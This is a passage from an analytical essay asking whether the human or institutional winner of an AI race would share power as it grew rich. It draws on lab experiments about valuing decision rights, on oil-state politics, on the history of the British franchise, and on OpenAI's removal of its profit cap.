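The happiness data are reasonably good from about $15,000 to $200,000 a year, which is fewer than four doublings. A thousandfold increase in wealth is ten doublings, and going from one star to the 10<sup>20</sup> that may be within reach takes about 66. Billionaires provide some evidence about greater wealth, since someone with $100 billion already has a million times as much as someone with $100,000. But there are few of them, and they can buy only what exists today, which doesn't include an extra thousand years of life or a galaxy.

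The estimates also describe people and households, while the winner may be a state. A state with 300 million citizens needs 300 million times a person's wealth for its citizens to be, on average, as rich as that person, so its wants could take much longer to run out.

A more serious difficulty is that surveys could entirely miss a tiny ambition that becomes more important as wealth grows. Suppose someone's utility is −1/*W* + *W*/1,000,000, where *W* is their wealth. The first term levels off quickly, while the second keeps rising at a tiny, constant rate. At a wealth of 1 unit, the second term contributes one millionth as much to the value of an extra unit as the first does, and no survey could detect it. At 1,000 units the two terms contribute equally, and above that the second contributes more.

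With 1 unit, this person would lose about 1 point of utility by giving away half. With 1,000 units, they would lose only 0.0015 points by giving away half, and an economist with data up to that level would reasonably conclude that abundance was removing almost all the sacrifice from generosity. With a million units, they would lose 0.5 points by giving away half, more than three hundred times as much as at 1,000. At that level, they would still lose only about a millionth of a point by giving away a single unit, so keeping a promise of a fixed minimum income would still require very little sacrifice.

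## Whether people value control for its own sake

So far, the control cost has come entirely from outcomes, because the winner loses when other people choose something it likes less. The cost may have a second part if the winner values control for its own sake, meaning that it would give something up to make a decision even if the outcome were no better. Such a winner would lose something by sharing decisions even with people who always chose what it would have chosen, so agreement about values could never reduce its control cost to zero.

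Everyday behavior is poor evidence of whether people value control for its own sake, because people with power usually also get higher pay, more respect and results they prefer. Economists have therefore built laboratory games without those advantages to test whether people will still pay to make decisions themselves.

### The price of handing over a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced the standard method. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a risky project and can pass that right to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that player pays for the effort. One version usually pays the principal a little more, and the other pays the agent a little more.

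In one of the ten games, the principal gets 220 points if her favoured version succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of 60 reduces her earnings by 36 points. If she cares only about her average earnings, 60 is her best choice. It leaves her with 184 points six times in ten and 64 otherwise, an average of 136.

The principal states the lowest effort at which she would let the agent make the decision, and the agent chooses his effort without seeing her number. He gets the decision only if his effort is at least that high. Her best answer is the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, because a higher minimum could leave her with a decision she would rather delegate, and a lower one could give away a decision she would rather keep.

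When the agent runs his favoured version with effort *e*, the principal earns 100 + 0.9*e* on average. She earns an average of 136 when *e* is 40, so a principal who cares only about average earnings should demand an effort of 40.

A principal who demands a minimum effort of 65 may like being in charge, but she may also dislike risk or care what the agent earns. To address these other explanations, the second half of the experiment shows her pairs of lotteries based on her earlier answers, though she isn't told this. The control lottery pays both players what they could have earned if she had kept the decision. The delegation lottery pays them what they could have earned if the agent had taken over with exactly her minimum effort. Neither player is in charge in either lottery. For each one, the principal states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. A random draw then decides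 whether she gets a payment or plays the lottery, so she again does best by answering honestly.

In the first half she was indifferent between these two prospects, when one of them came with the right to decide. If she now thinks the delegation lottery is worth more, the difference must be what that right was worth to her. As a fraction of the control lottery's value, the premium is

(value of delegation lottery − value of control lottery) / value of control lottery.

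Bartling and colleagues' Swiss subjects had an average premium of 16.7 per cent. In the game above, a principal with that premium and no dislike of risk would demand effort of about 65 instead of 40. A large majority of subjects valued the right to decide beyond its usefulness, and Bartling and colleagues argued that loss aversion, an illusion of control and concern for the agent could not explain this preference.

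Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 principals, in a follow-up with the same main title, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They found 17.0 per cent, an unusually close replication for economics. But participants earned only about €25 each, and the outcome did not affect how they lived.

Bartling and colleagues also varied the games and found that the premium was higher when more money was at stake, and also when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. The second finding suggests that agreement may not make sharing easy. Agreement makes a winner less likely to dislike the result, but people in this experiment were no less attached to deciding when their interests were more aligned.

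A principal who keeps the decision controls her own earnings, controls the agent's, and keeps the agent from controlling hers. The premium could come from any of these three, which have very different implications for a winner.

### Paying to choose for strangers

Deciding what the future should be used for means deciding how other people will live. The closest experimental match is in *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025), where people paid to decide how to divide money between two strangers. The study recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico.

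Each participant first made ten choices between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other a different amount. After each choice, a computer adjusted that amount to find the one that made the two options equally good to the participant. For example, one person might find 2,000 each as good as 3,000 for one stranger and 1,500 for the other.

The participant then saw the same two options again, with two new strangers, and could either pick an option or let another participant pick. Choosing sometimes cost money and sometimes earned a bonus. The participant's own pay didn't otherwise depend on the choice, nobody was watching, and the options were equally attractive, so someone who cares only about outcomes should pay nothing to choose.

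Gomez-Martinez and Herz found a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent paid to choose, 39.8 per cent put no value on choosing, and 18.8 per cent paid to avoid it. Those who paid to choose gave up an average of 8.2 per cent of the 2,000 points they had for this part of the experiment, or about 14 pence. The average over everyone was 2.5 per cent, or about 4 pence. Some of the payment may have been for a better outcome if a participant was not actually indifferent, but the average was still 2.2 per cent among the 1,005 people whose first ten choices were perfectly consistent.

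Many people like deciding for others, but most of them like it only slightly. Fourteen pence is so little that curiosity or boredom could explain part of this preference.

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) used larger sums, in sessions with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. Each student decided as if they were player A, who was paired with a player B. By default, both players received $12.30. A could instead pay a price that varied by round, up to $2, for the right to set B's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Everyone had to type something after deciding, so that nobody would pay merely to have something to do.

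Some students might pay because they want B to have more money, or less. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore later offered them the same results without the power to choose B's payment. A student who had paid $1 and given B $15 now chose between two fixed outcomes. She could take $11.30 and have B get $15, or they could each get $12.30. If she had paid so that B would get $15, she should choose the first outcome again. Switching to the second meant that she had paid for the act of choosing.

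About 28 per cent of the students switched in this way and showed no sign of caring about B's payment itself. They were willing to give up more than a tenth of their potential earnings. Including students who also cared about B's payment, 36 per cent valued power, while about 47 per cent kept their money. Prices moved in steps of 25 cents, so a weaker preference for power would not have been detected.

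These students wanted to determine what happened to another person, not just affect it. In one variation, Pikulina and Tergiman replaced player B with a charity and kept the same range of choices, and almost nobody paid for power. In another, paying only caused a computer to pick B's amount at random, and the taste for power virtually disappeared.

A vote lies somewhere between determining an outcome and merely affecting it. A winner with a 60 per cent chance of prevailing keeps 60 per cent of the value it gets from outcomes, but it might keep much less than 60 per cent of the pleasure of deciding. This is a guess, and it may fit a vote less well than a random draw, because a vote at least expresses the voter's wishes.

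In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let participants spend up to $2 on power over a partner's earnings. The more they spent, the further they could move those earnings from $12.30. They often bought a wider range than they used. If somebody pays enough to add $6 and then adds only $2, the partner's gain can't explain the full payment. Many also spent as much on control over a partner's "points", which had no cash value, as on control over earnings.

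People used the power in different ways. Gidseg classed 28 per cent as benevolent, because they never reduced a partner's earnings, and 10 per cent as malevolent, because they never increased them. The largest group, 37 per cent, both increased and reduced a partner's earnings. The remaining 24 per cent bought power at most once, and all of those who did used it to give their partner more. Gidseg suggests that this last group might be best suited to hold power, although they are unlikely to seek it.

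Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people who paid more to choose for strangers put less weight on equality when dividing money. They also had more favourable views of army rule and of strong leaders who need not bother with elections, and less favourable views of democracy. These are only correlations, and they don't predict how any one person would behave. But if people who enjoy power are more likely to compete for it, the eventual winner is more likely to be someone who would miss having it and who already had a low opinion of shared decisions.

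If the people who paid to avoid choosing ended up in power, they would find it unusually easy to keep a promise to share decisions. Giving up control would be a benefit in itself for them, and they might welcome an assembly that made the decision for them.

### Keeping others out, and carrying out one's own plan

People in other experiments hardly valued power for its own sake. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) separates power from freedom, meaning control over one's own outcome, and from interference, meaning someone else's control over that outcome. In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne played in pairs, and one player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card.

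In a typical round, one card was worth 75 points to the bidder and the other 25. If she won the right to choose, she would see which card was better for her and take it. If she lost, the other player would pick the card that suited him, without knowing which she preferred, so she would get the better one half the time. Winning was therefore worth 25 points on average. A bidder who disliked risk might bid more than that, so Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each person's attitude to risk with a series of lottery choices. Even after they allowed for it, bids were too high by about a fifth of the difference in value between the two cards.

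The experimenters then removed possible motives for overbidding one at a time. In half the rounds of the main treatments, the other player would get 70 points whichever card the bidder picked, so winning gave her no power over him. Bids did not fall noticeably. In a separate treatment, the winning bidder got a box with a single card, which always paid her the higher amount. Winning left her nothing to choose and only kept the other player from choosing for her. People overbid by about as much as before.

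A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of bidders, depending on the treatment, while a liking for power best explained fewer than 5 per cent. The range depends partly on a small group, because the analysis of the single-card treatment covers only 22 bidders. In the other treatments, freedom and freedom from interference always came together, so it was impossible to tell them apart.

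The promise would be easier to keep for a winner that mainly wants to keep other people out of its affairs. Like the private winner described earlier, it could let an assembly decide about distant galaxies and hardly notice. It would need a constitution that protects its home, its body and perhaps a generous territory. But the promise would be harder to keep if the winner thinks of the whole future as its own affair, since every vote would then feel like interference.

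Neri and Rommeswinkel's result differs less from Pikulina and Tergiman's than it appears to. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders could not see what either card was worth to the other player, so they had power over him without knowing how their choice would affect him. Pikulina and Tergiman's students also stopped paying when they could no longer determine the result. A winner deciding whether digital minds may vote would know quite well whom the decision affected and how, so the experiments with visible consequences seem the better guide.

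Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used Bartling and colleagues' game but changed who would take over from the principal. In one treatment it was another person, as before. In a second it was a computer program, so the principal had no power over another person and no interference from one to fear. In a third, a program decided on behalf of a person who only collected the earnings, so the principal still had power over that person but did not have to fear their interference.

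Comparing the premiums separates three motives. The premium against the program alone measures self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. The premium in the third treatment minus the premium in the second measures the wish for power, and the premium in the first minus the premium in the third measures the wish for independence from other people. The table shows the results for 274 principals in points, with 100 points worth €2.50 or 300 yen.

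| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. The negative figures for Japan would mean that people there slightly preferred to avoid power and were more willing to hand the decision to a person than to a program, but the evidence for either is weak. Each treatment had 41 to 58 principals per country, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for power or independence.

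Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter. They suggest the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence. Their principals had chosen a project and an effort level before they knew who would be in charge, whereas Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders had not yet seen their cards. If this explains the difference between the two studies' results, the timing of a request to share control matters. A company that has not decided what to do with the galaxies may mostly want to be left alone, while one that has spent ten years on a detailed plan would also have to set that plan aside if it shared control.

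A winner that values self-reliance may not want a neutral AI system to settle disputed questions, even though no rival would then have power over it. The French and Japanese principals were just as reluctant to hand their decision to a program as to another person. But the wish for self-reliance may be easy to satisfy in another way. Someone who wants to carry out their own plan may be content to do so in one place, and the division of territory described earlier would leave plenty of places.

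### When the winner is a group or already holds the power

The winner is more likely to be a government or a company than one person, and groups may care less than individuals about deciding for its own sake. Buffat and colleagues tested this by having 30 pairs of students play the principal. Each pair could chat for as long as they liked but had to agree on every answer.

The average premium was similar for pairs (17.6 per cent) and individuals (17.0 per cent), but pairs differed widely. In 21 pairs, both members said afterwards that they had neither felt excluded nor given up. Their premium was only 8.6 per cent, and in four of the ten games it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the other nine pairs, at least one member was unhappy with how they had decided, and the premium was 38.7 per cent.

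Nine pairs is a very small sample. The students also described their teamwork after they finished, so a difficult partner may have caused both the high premium and the complaints. Buffat and colleagues did find other signs of trouble in those pairs. Their members agreed less often on a first proposal and were more likely to confirm one before discussing it.

If the pattern holds for larger groups, a divided board would be less willing than a harmonious one to let outsiders share in the decision, even though it might benefit more from an outside process for settling values.

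A winner will also have held power for some time before anyone asks it to share. In *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power*, Foster, Nagler and Thornton (2021) studied how holding power affects the price people put on it. Their 128 participants, students at the University of New South Wales, played the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. Everyone practised both roles. Before the last round, Foster and colleagues assigned each student one role at random and let them trade roles. Those with the dictator's role named the lowest price at which they would sell it, and the others named the most they would pay for it.

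People who held control asked for more to give it up than others offered to get it. Economists call this gap an endowment effect, and it also appears with mugs and lottery tickets. It is a second reason why a promise made before the end of the AI race could turn out to be harder to keep than it seemed. The company that wins will already have control, so it may value control more than it did when it made the promise.

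The gap was smaller among generous students. Those who had given away more in the practice rounds offered more to become dictator, but did not ask for less to give up the role. Only generosity in the final round was associated with a lower asking price. A kind person may want power to do good with it, so a kind winner may not give up control easily.

A dictator can keep all the money, so even someone with no interest in power should pay something for the role. Prices in this market therefore don't isolate how much people value power.

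### What wealth would do to the price

These experiments suggest that many people value control for its own sake, though usually only modestly. The dispute about abundance depends on whether this preference stays the same when people become much richer.

Suppose that holding a decision is worth a fixed amount of utility, *d*, on top of whatever the holder's wealth is worth. Under logarithmic utility, the most that someone with wealth *W* would pay for it is the *x* that solves

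ln(*W* − *x*) + *d* = ln *W*.

The answer is *x* = *W*(1 − e<sup>−*d*</sup>), so rich and poor people would pay the same share of their wealth. Other utility functions give other shares. The table starts with a person who has one unit of wealth and would pay a tenth of it, roughly the share of potential earnings that Pikulina and Tergiman's power-seekers paid. It then shows what share the same person would pay after becoming richer.

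| Value of wealth *W* | Share paid at 1 unit | At 10 units | At 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* (linear) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| ln *W* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| −1/*W* | 10% | 53% | 92% |

The last row is a problem for the argument from abundance, which works best for a winner to whom extra wealth quickly loses its value. Such a winner would also hand over most of its fortune to stay in charge, because it wants little else. Its temptation to take back control is still *d*, the same as when it was poor, and no payment from others could make up for losing control.

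The philosopher Bertrand Russell expected something like this, writing that people assured of moderate comfort will pursue power rather than wealth. Pikulina and Tergiman quote the passage at the head of their paper. The table assumes that *d* does not shrink as people grow richer, but it might. Bostrom and colleagues claim that typical people have diminishing utility in power, which makes it plausible that they would eventually want no more of it.

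None of these experiments randomly made some people richer than others and then offered them the same decision. Pikulina and Tergiman started everyone with $12.30. Neri and Rommeswinkel varied the other player's endowment between 0 and 100 points, but the bidder always had 100. Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs in half of their games, which raised the stakes of the decision but not the wealth of the person making it. Abundance would do both at once, making a winner richer and raising the stakes of every decision.

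Foster and colleagues came closest. Students who did well in a letter-finding task received 240 units of experimental money before the last round, and the rest received 120. The better-paid students asked 2.12 times as much to give up the dictator's role and offered 1.85 times as much to get it. These ratios are consistent with valuing control at a constant share of wealth, as in the logarithmic row, but they could also reflect the role's monetary value, which was about twice as high for the better-paid students because the dictator divided the endowment. The two groups also differed in how well they had done the task.

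Gomez-Martinez and Herz recorded their participants' incomes outside the experiment. Participants paid about 2 points less on average for each additional £10,000 of income, compared with an average payment of 50 points, and the result was at most weakly significant. Among people whose choices were perfectly consistent, the difference was about 1 point or less and could easily be due to chance. Participants in Mexico, the poorest of the six countries, paid more than three times as much on average as those in the United States.

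Taken at face value, both comparisons favour the argument from abundance. A few pence matter less to a richer person, so someone who became richer but wanted power just as much should pay at least as much for it as before. But people with different incomes also differ in upbringing, occupation and how they treat small sums in online studies. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also picked the six countries partly because their attitudes to hierarchy differ.

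A better test would keep the two strangers and the two equally attractive divisions, but randomly give some choosers £2 and others £2,000 before offering them the choice. The richer group would have to be able to pay well over the present limit of 42 pence, or the experimenters could not tell whether people pay a fixed amount for control or a fixed share of their money. Lottery winners would allow a wider comparison, because chance makes some of them thousands of times richer than others who bought the same kind of ticket.

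## What states and AI companies have done as they grew rich

Experiments can't test whether people would share power after becoming a thousand times richer, but oil booms offer a milder case. When oil prices rise, a government's income may double in a few years without any effort of its own. Some oil states have shared that money widely, but few have shared control. European elites of the nineteenth century eventually gave up some of their money and control, and several AI companies have already had to choose how much of each to keep.

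Oil income resembles the income an AI winner would receive, because a ruler can collect it without much help from the population. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that resource-rich states neglect their citizens because their money doesn't come from taxing people's work, and that AI could put every powerful state and company in the same position. The record of oil states only partly supports this, since some treat their citizens very generously.

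### Who collects the oil money

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes the usual explanation of how oil keeps authoritarian rulers in power. Oil gives the ruler a large income that doesn't come from taxes. He uses it to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens demand for democracy, and to pay the armed forces well enough that they will suppress whatever demand remains.

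Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democratic, but oil may not be the reason. A country's history could leave it with both a dictatorship and an economy that depends on raw materials. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found no sign that resources made countries less democratic.

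Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed data from Haber and Menaldo, who had examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of these countries and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. But most countries became more democratic in the late twentieth century, so oil could have slowed democratization even in the oil states that made progress. Testing for this requires comparing them with countries that lacked oil.

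Looking at the long period as a whole also obscures how much governments' oil income grew. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. For most of that time a few Western companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, mostly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

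Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

The effect on an individual country is less dramatic, and its size depends on when the change began. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Even among the affected producers, oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy over time. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, because the records of when governments took control are poor.

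Oil may have done little harm to democracy until rulers could collect the money themselves. The winner of an AI race would collect its income directly, with no foreign company in between.

Oil production eventually falls, so researchers can also test whether countries become more democratic as it declines. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic, so a better measure is how far these countries departed from the general trend among oil producers. After 15 years, their democracy scores were about nine points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it in countries whose output peaked after 1980.

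Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of national output in the first decade after the peak, while protests became more common and elections more competitive. Killings and torture by the state did not increase, so these rulers apparently could not or would not stop the protesters by force. Something else may have happened at about the same time as each peak, but there was no similar movement towards democracy in the ten years before it. These rulers shared more control as they got poorer, contrary to the argument from abundance, under which a ruler should find it easier to share as he gets richer.

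### Richer rulers with more to lose

A government may pump more oil because it is in political trouble, so comparing production with political change can confuse cause and effect. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, avoided this problem by using world prices, which few countries can influence. They identified the main export commodity of each of 131 countries, such as oil for Nigeria and coffee for El Salvador, and examined what happened to the political system after that commodity's price rose between 1962 and 2009.

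Higher prices had no detectable effect on democracies. Autocracies became more autocratic, and the weaker ones changed the most. On a scale from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy, a 10 per cent price rise eventually lowered the score of a country at −2 by about 1.65 points and that of a country at −6 by about 0.8 points. In the most firmly established autocracies, the effect was close to zero.

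Kazakhstan is one of their examples. The price of oil doubled in the three years before 2002. That year the president introduced strict conditions for registering a political party, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight. He also imprisoned two opposition leaders, and the country's score dropped from −4 to −6.

Caselli and Tesei explain this with a model in which a ruler divides the country's resource income between his own consumption and efforts to stay in power, which range from buying votes to violent repression. More income gives him more to spend and also makes power more valuable, because whoever holds office next year will get next year's income.

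Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a fair contest, and that spending one unit on repression raises this to 70 per cent. If office brings three units next year, the extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.6 units, less than the repression costs, so he allows the contest. If office brings 100 units, the extra 20 points are worth 20 units, so he pays for repression.

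The ruler in this example has linear utility, but diminishing returns would not necessarily make him gentler. If his utility were logarithmic, spending one unit on a police force would lower it by about 0.01 when he has 100 units and by about 0.0001 when he has 10,000. Spending that unit on a minimum income would lower it by the same amount, so growth makes both easier for him to afford.

The model also includes ego rents, the rewards of office other than money. Where these are small, a country can become much richer from its resources before the ruler stops allowing fair contests. Caselli and Tesei suggest this may be one reason Norway is still a democracy. Other possible reasons are that its citizens are less deferential, or that its politicians cannot rely on existing structures of power such as ethnic loyalties.

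The established autocracies are the closest match to a winner that nobody can remove. Their rulers already spend so much on staying in power that spending more would barely strengthen their hold. Becoming richer didn't make them noticeably harsher or more willing to share control.

These windfalls were tiny compared with what AI might bring. In the average country, the main export was worth about 7 per cent of national output, so a 10 per cent rise in its price added only about 0.7 per cent. The study is good evidence of how governments react to a few prosperous years, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to an economy that grows a hundredfold.

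In *Resource curse or resource blessing*, researchers in Sussex and Copenhagen followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010. Giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only in the less democratic countries, but large mineral discoveries protected leaders everywhere. Democracy is therefore not a complete defence against incumbents who benefit from sudden wealth.

### Qatar and Norway

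Qatar has shared a great deal of money with its citizens. It is one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, and International IDEA's *Qatar* notes that this pays for "expensive citizen benefits". According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Qatar* (2026), output per person is about $126,000 a year, adjusted for prices. Only about 12 per cent of the 3.1 million residents are citizens, so these benefits go to fewer than 400,000 people. Most of the other residents are migrant workers, many of whom face unpaid wages and unsafe conditions.

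Qatar's emir, whose family has ruled since the 1860s, has kept control. In October 2021 the country held its first election for the Shura Council, an advisory assembly with limited powers. Voters chose 30 of the 45 members, the emir appointed the rest, and political parties remained illegal. By law, only people whose families had been in Qatar since about 1930 could vote or stand, which excluded thousands of citizens. Some of them found out only then that the state did not regard them as original Qataris. Excluded citizens held the largest protests in ten years, the police arrested several people, and courts later gave life sentences to some of those who had joined or supported the protests.

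The emir proposed ending the elections rather than letting everyone vote, saying that he put unity above any other consideration. In a referendum in November 2024, 90.6 per cent of voters agreed, on a turnout of 84 per cent. The same changes gave naturalised citizens equal political rights, although citizens would no longer elect a national assembly.

Bertelsmann Stiftung finds that Qataris are very satisfied with their government, and that many see the *majalis*, traditional gatherings where people discuss public affairs, as a form of democracy. This may suggest that well-paid citizens don't much mind losing the vote, but a referendum cannot measure that reliably in a country that imprisons people for protesting about an election law. The emir took the elections back after one attempt, even though an advisory council could hardly have taken much money or control from him.

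In June 2024 the partly elected council proposed that domestic workers should again need their employer's permission to leave the country. When a ruler shares control with a small group, that group may use its influence against people outside it.

Norway has shared both money and control. It gave every adult the right to vote in 1913, more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. The state taxes oil profits heavily and saves much of the money in a publicly owned fund, and the elected parliament decides how much to spend each year.

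The political scientist Terry Karl credits two advantages that Norway had before the oil. Its civil service and parliament had established ways to handle disputes and correct mistakes, and kept people from using politics to grab oil money. The country was also already prosperous, so its government did not urgently need new income. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, summarise this argument but point out that Norway is only one country and differs from Iran or Venezuela in many other ways.

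Qatar has long been rich without becoming democratic, which counts against the view that prosperity made the difference in Norway, a view that would support the argument from abundance. The price study also counts against it, since its democracies included poor countries, such as India, as well as rich ones. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* reaches a similar result by a different method. It compares each of 12 oil countries with a weighted combination of similar countries that had no oil boom. In most cases oil eventually made a country less democratic than its comparison group, but not where democracy was already strong.

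### Money in weaker democracies

Comparing whole countries always leaves some doubt about what else differs between them. Brazil allows a cleaner test because a fixed formula gives coastal towns a share of the royalties from offshore oil. The amount depends on the town's location and population, the output of nearby wells, and the world oil price. Local politicians control none of these, and the wells are so far out at sea that they affect most towns only through the payments.

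Bhavnani and colleagues studied about 950 municipalities and found that oil money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. In those places mayors hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their own campaigns, and turnout rose. These mayors shared some of the money, but in ways that helped them keep control. Where the legislature, courts and auditors were strong, a mayor who tried this was more likely to get caught.

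These mayors could still lose an election, and the national government would have stopped any who refused to hold one. The results from Brazil are therefore about how a politician can use money to win under existing rules, whereas a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could change those rules.

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, may be today's closest example of sudden abundance. ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits off its coast in 2015 and began commercial production in 2019. The national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Swenson and Schmoll write in *Ballots over Barrels* (2026) that Guyana's output per person, once similar to Peru's, was set to pass that of the United States in 2026.

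In the 2020 election, somebody altered the vote counts in favour of the governing party. A recount confirmed that the party had lost, but its leader refused to concede for five months. Conceding would have meant giving up control of an enormous new oil income, so this looks like a case of oil corrupting a democracy.

Swenson and Schmoll disagree. Guyana's two main parties draw their support from different ethnic groups, and whichever wins takes nearly all the power. Leaders of both had behaved badly long before the oil money arrived. One party ruled as a dictatorship from 1968 until the reforms that led to free elections in 1992. The other won that year and, once in office, dropped its promise to share power. In 2014 its president suspended parliament to avoid losing a confidence vote.

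This is good evidence that oil did not create the struggle, and it suggests that wealth does not end such struggles. Guyana's politicians now have far more money to divide, but demands for constitutional reform have produced few real changes. Under the present rules, each party can still gain control only if the other loses it.

### Why European elites shared the vote

Landowners in Britain and elsewhere gave up control. By 1884 most British men could vote, and taxes later rose substantially to pay for schools, pensions and health care. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) why these elites didn't offer the poor money and keep the vote for themselves.

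Their answer depends on how often the poor could threaten a revolution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful revolt would bring the poor 10 units a year from then on, but that they can organise one only in a crisis, such as a bad harvest or a lost war. The elite will pay them up to 30 units in a crisis year not to revolt, but nothing in a quiet year, whatever it promised during the crisis.

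If a crisis comes every second year, the poor receive 15 units a year on average and have no reason to revolt, but if one comes every tenth year, they receive only three. A promise of larger payments in quiet years would not help, because nobody would believe it. The elite has to offer something that will still work after the crisis, and the vote does because it lets the poor set taxes themselves. If they then take 12 units a year, they are better off than after a revolt, and the elite keeps most of what it has.

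A permanently strong opposition may be less likely to win the right to vote, because the threat it poses makes rulers' promises of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had a large and well-organised socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

The British reform of 1832 fits the theory well. It followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. The reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million, also followed large demonstrations. The theory is less convincing for the reform of 1884, when there was less unrest and the elite had less to fear.

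Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). In their theory, many in the elite wanted to extend the vote because doing so would change what politicians offered them. A politician can win an election by giving favours to just over half the voters, or by providing something that benefits everyone, such as clean water. Favours work well when there are few voters.

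In a simple example, a politician can spend a budget of 100 units either on favours for some voters or on a water system worth 1.5 units to each person. If there are 100 voters, the politician can give the 51 needed for a majority almost two units each, which they prefer to the water. The other 49 get nothing, and the average voter gets one unit. If there are 1,000 voters, favours would give each of the 501 needed only 0.2 units, so the politician promises water instead. The original 100 voters then get 1.5 units each. Those who expected no favours do much better, and someone with a 50% chance of receiving them would also gain.

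Lizzeri and Persico apply this to Britain's crowded industrial towns, which badly needed sewers and clean water and spent much more on them as the century went on. In their account, industrial growth made public services more valuable, so part of the elite gained from sharing control with more voters. This supports the argument from abundance more than the theory of revolution does.

The two explanations can both be true of different reforms, or of different members of the same parliament, but they have different implications for an AI winner. If elites shared control out of fear, a winner with nothing to fear would lack that reason to share it. If they shared it because they were tired of losing out to one another, a large winning group might share control for the same reason, though a single ruler would not have that motive. For example, members of a governing party who expected its leader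 to keep the benefits for a few favourites could gain from giving everyone a vote.

Both explanations also assume that people who get the vote will keep it. British workers could still strike or riot after 1867, so taking the vote back would have been dangerous. The emir of Qatar met no comparable resistance when he moved to end legislative elections in 2024.

### OpenAI's promise about money

AI companies have not yet grown as rich as their founders expect, but they have already revised some of their promises. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

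In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, whose returns have no limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares to others.

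Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive from different total payouts, leaving out the warrant and any new shares. It assumes that all the capped claims add up to $1 trillion, an invented figure.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
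| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI has moderate success and much worse if it creates the abundance that the cap was designed for. The warrant would narrow the difference in the lower rows. OpenAI gave up the larger promise before it had to pay anything, but this does not refute the idea that a rich winner could afford to be generous, because a quarter of $100 trillion would still pay for an enormous amount of charity.

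Sam Altman said in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as if one project might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Investors could choose among those companies, so one that limited their returns would find it harder to raise money. A company that had already won would not have this problem, but it would also no longer need to please anyone by promising a cap.

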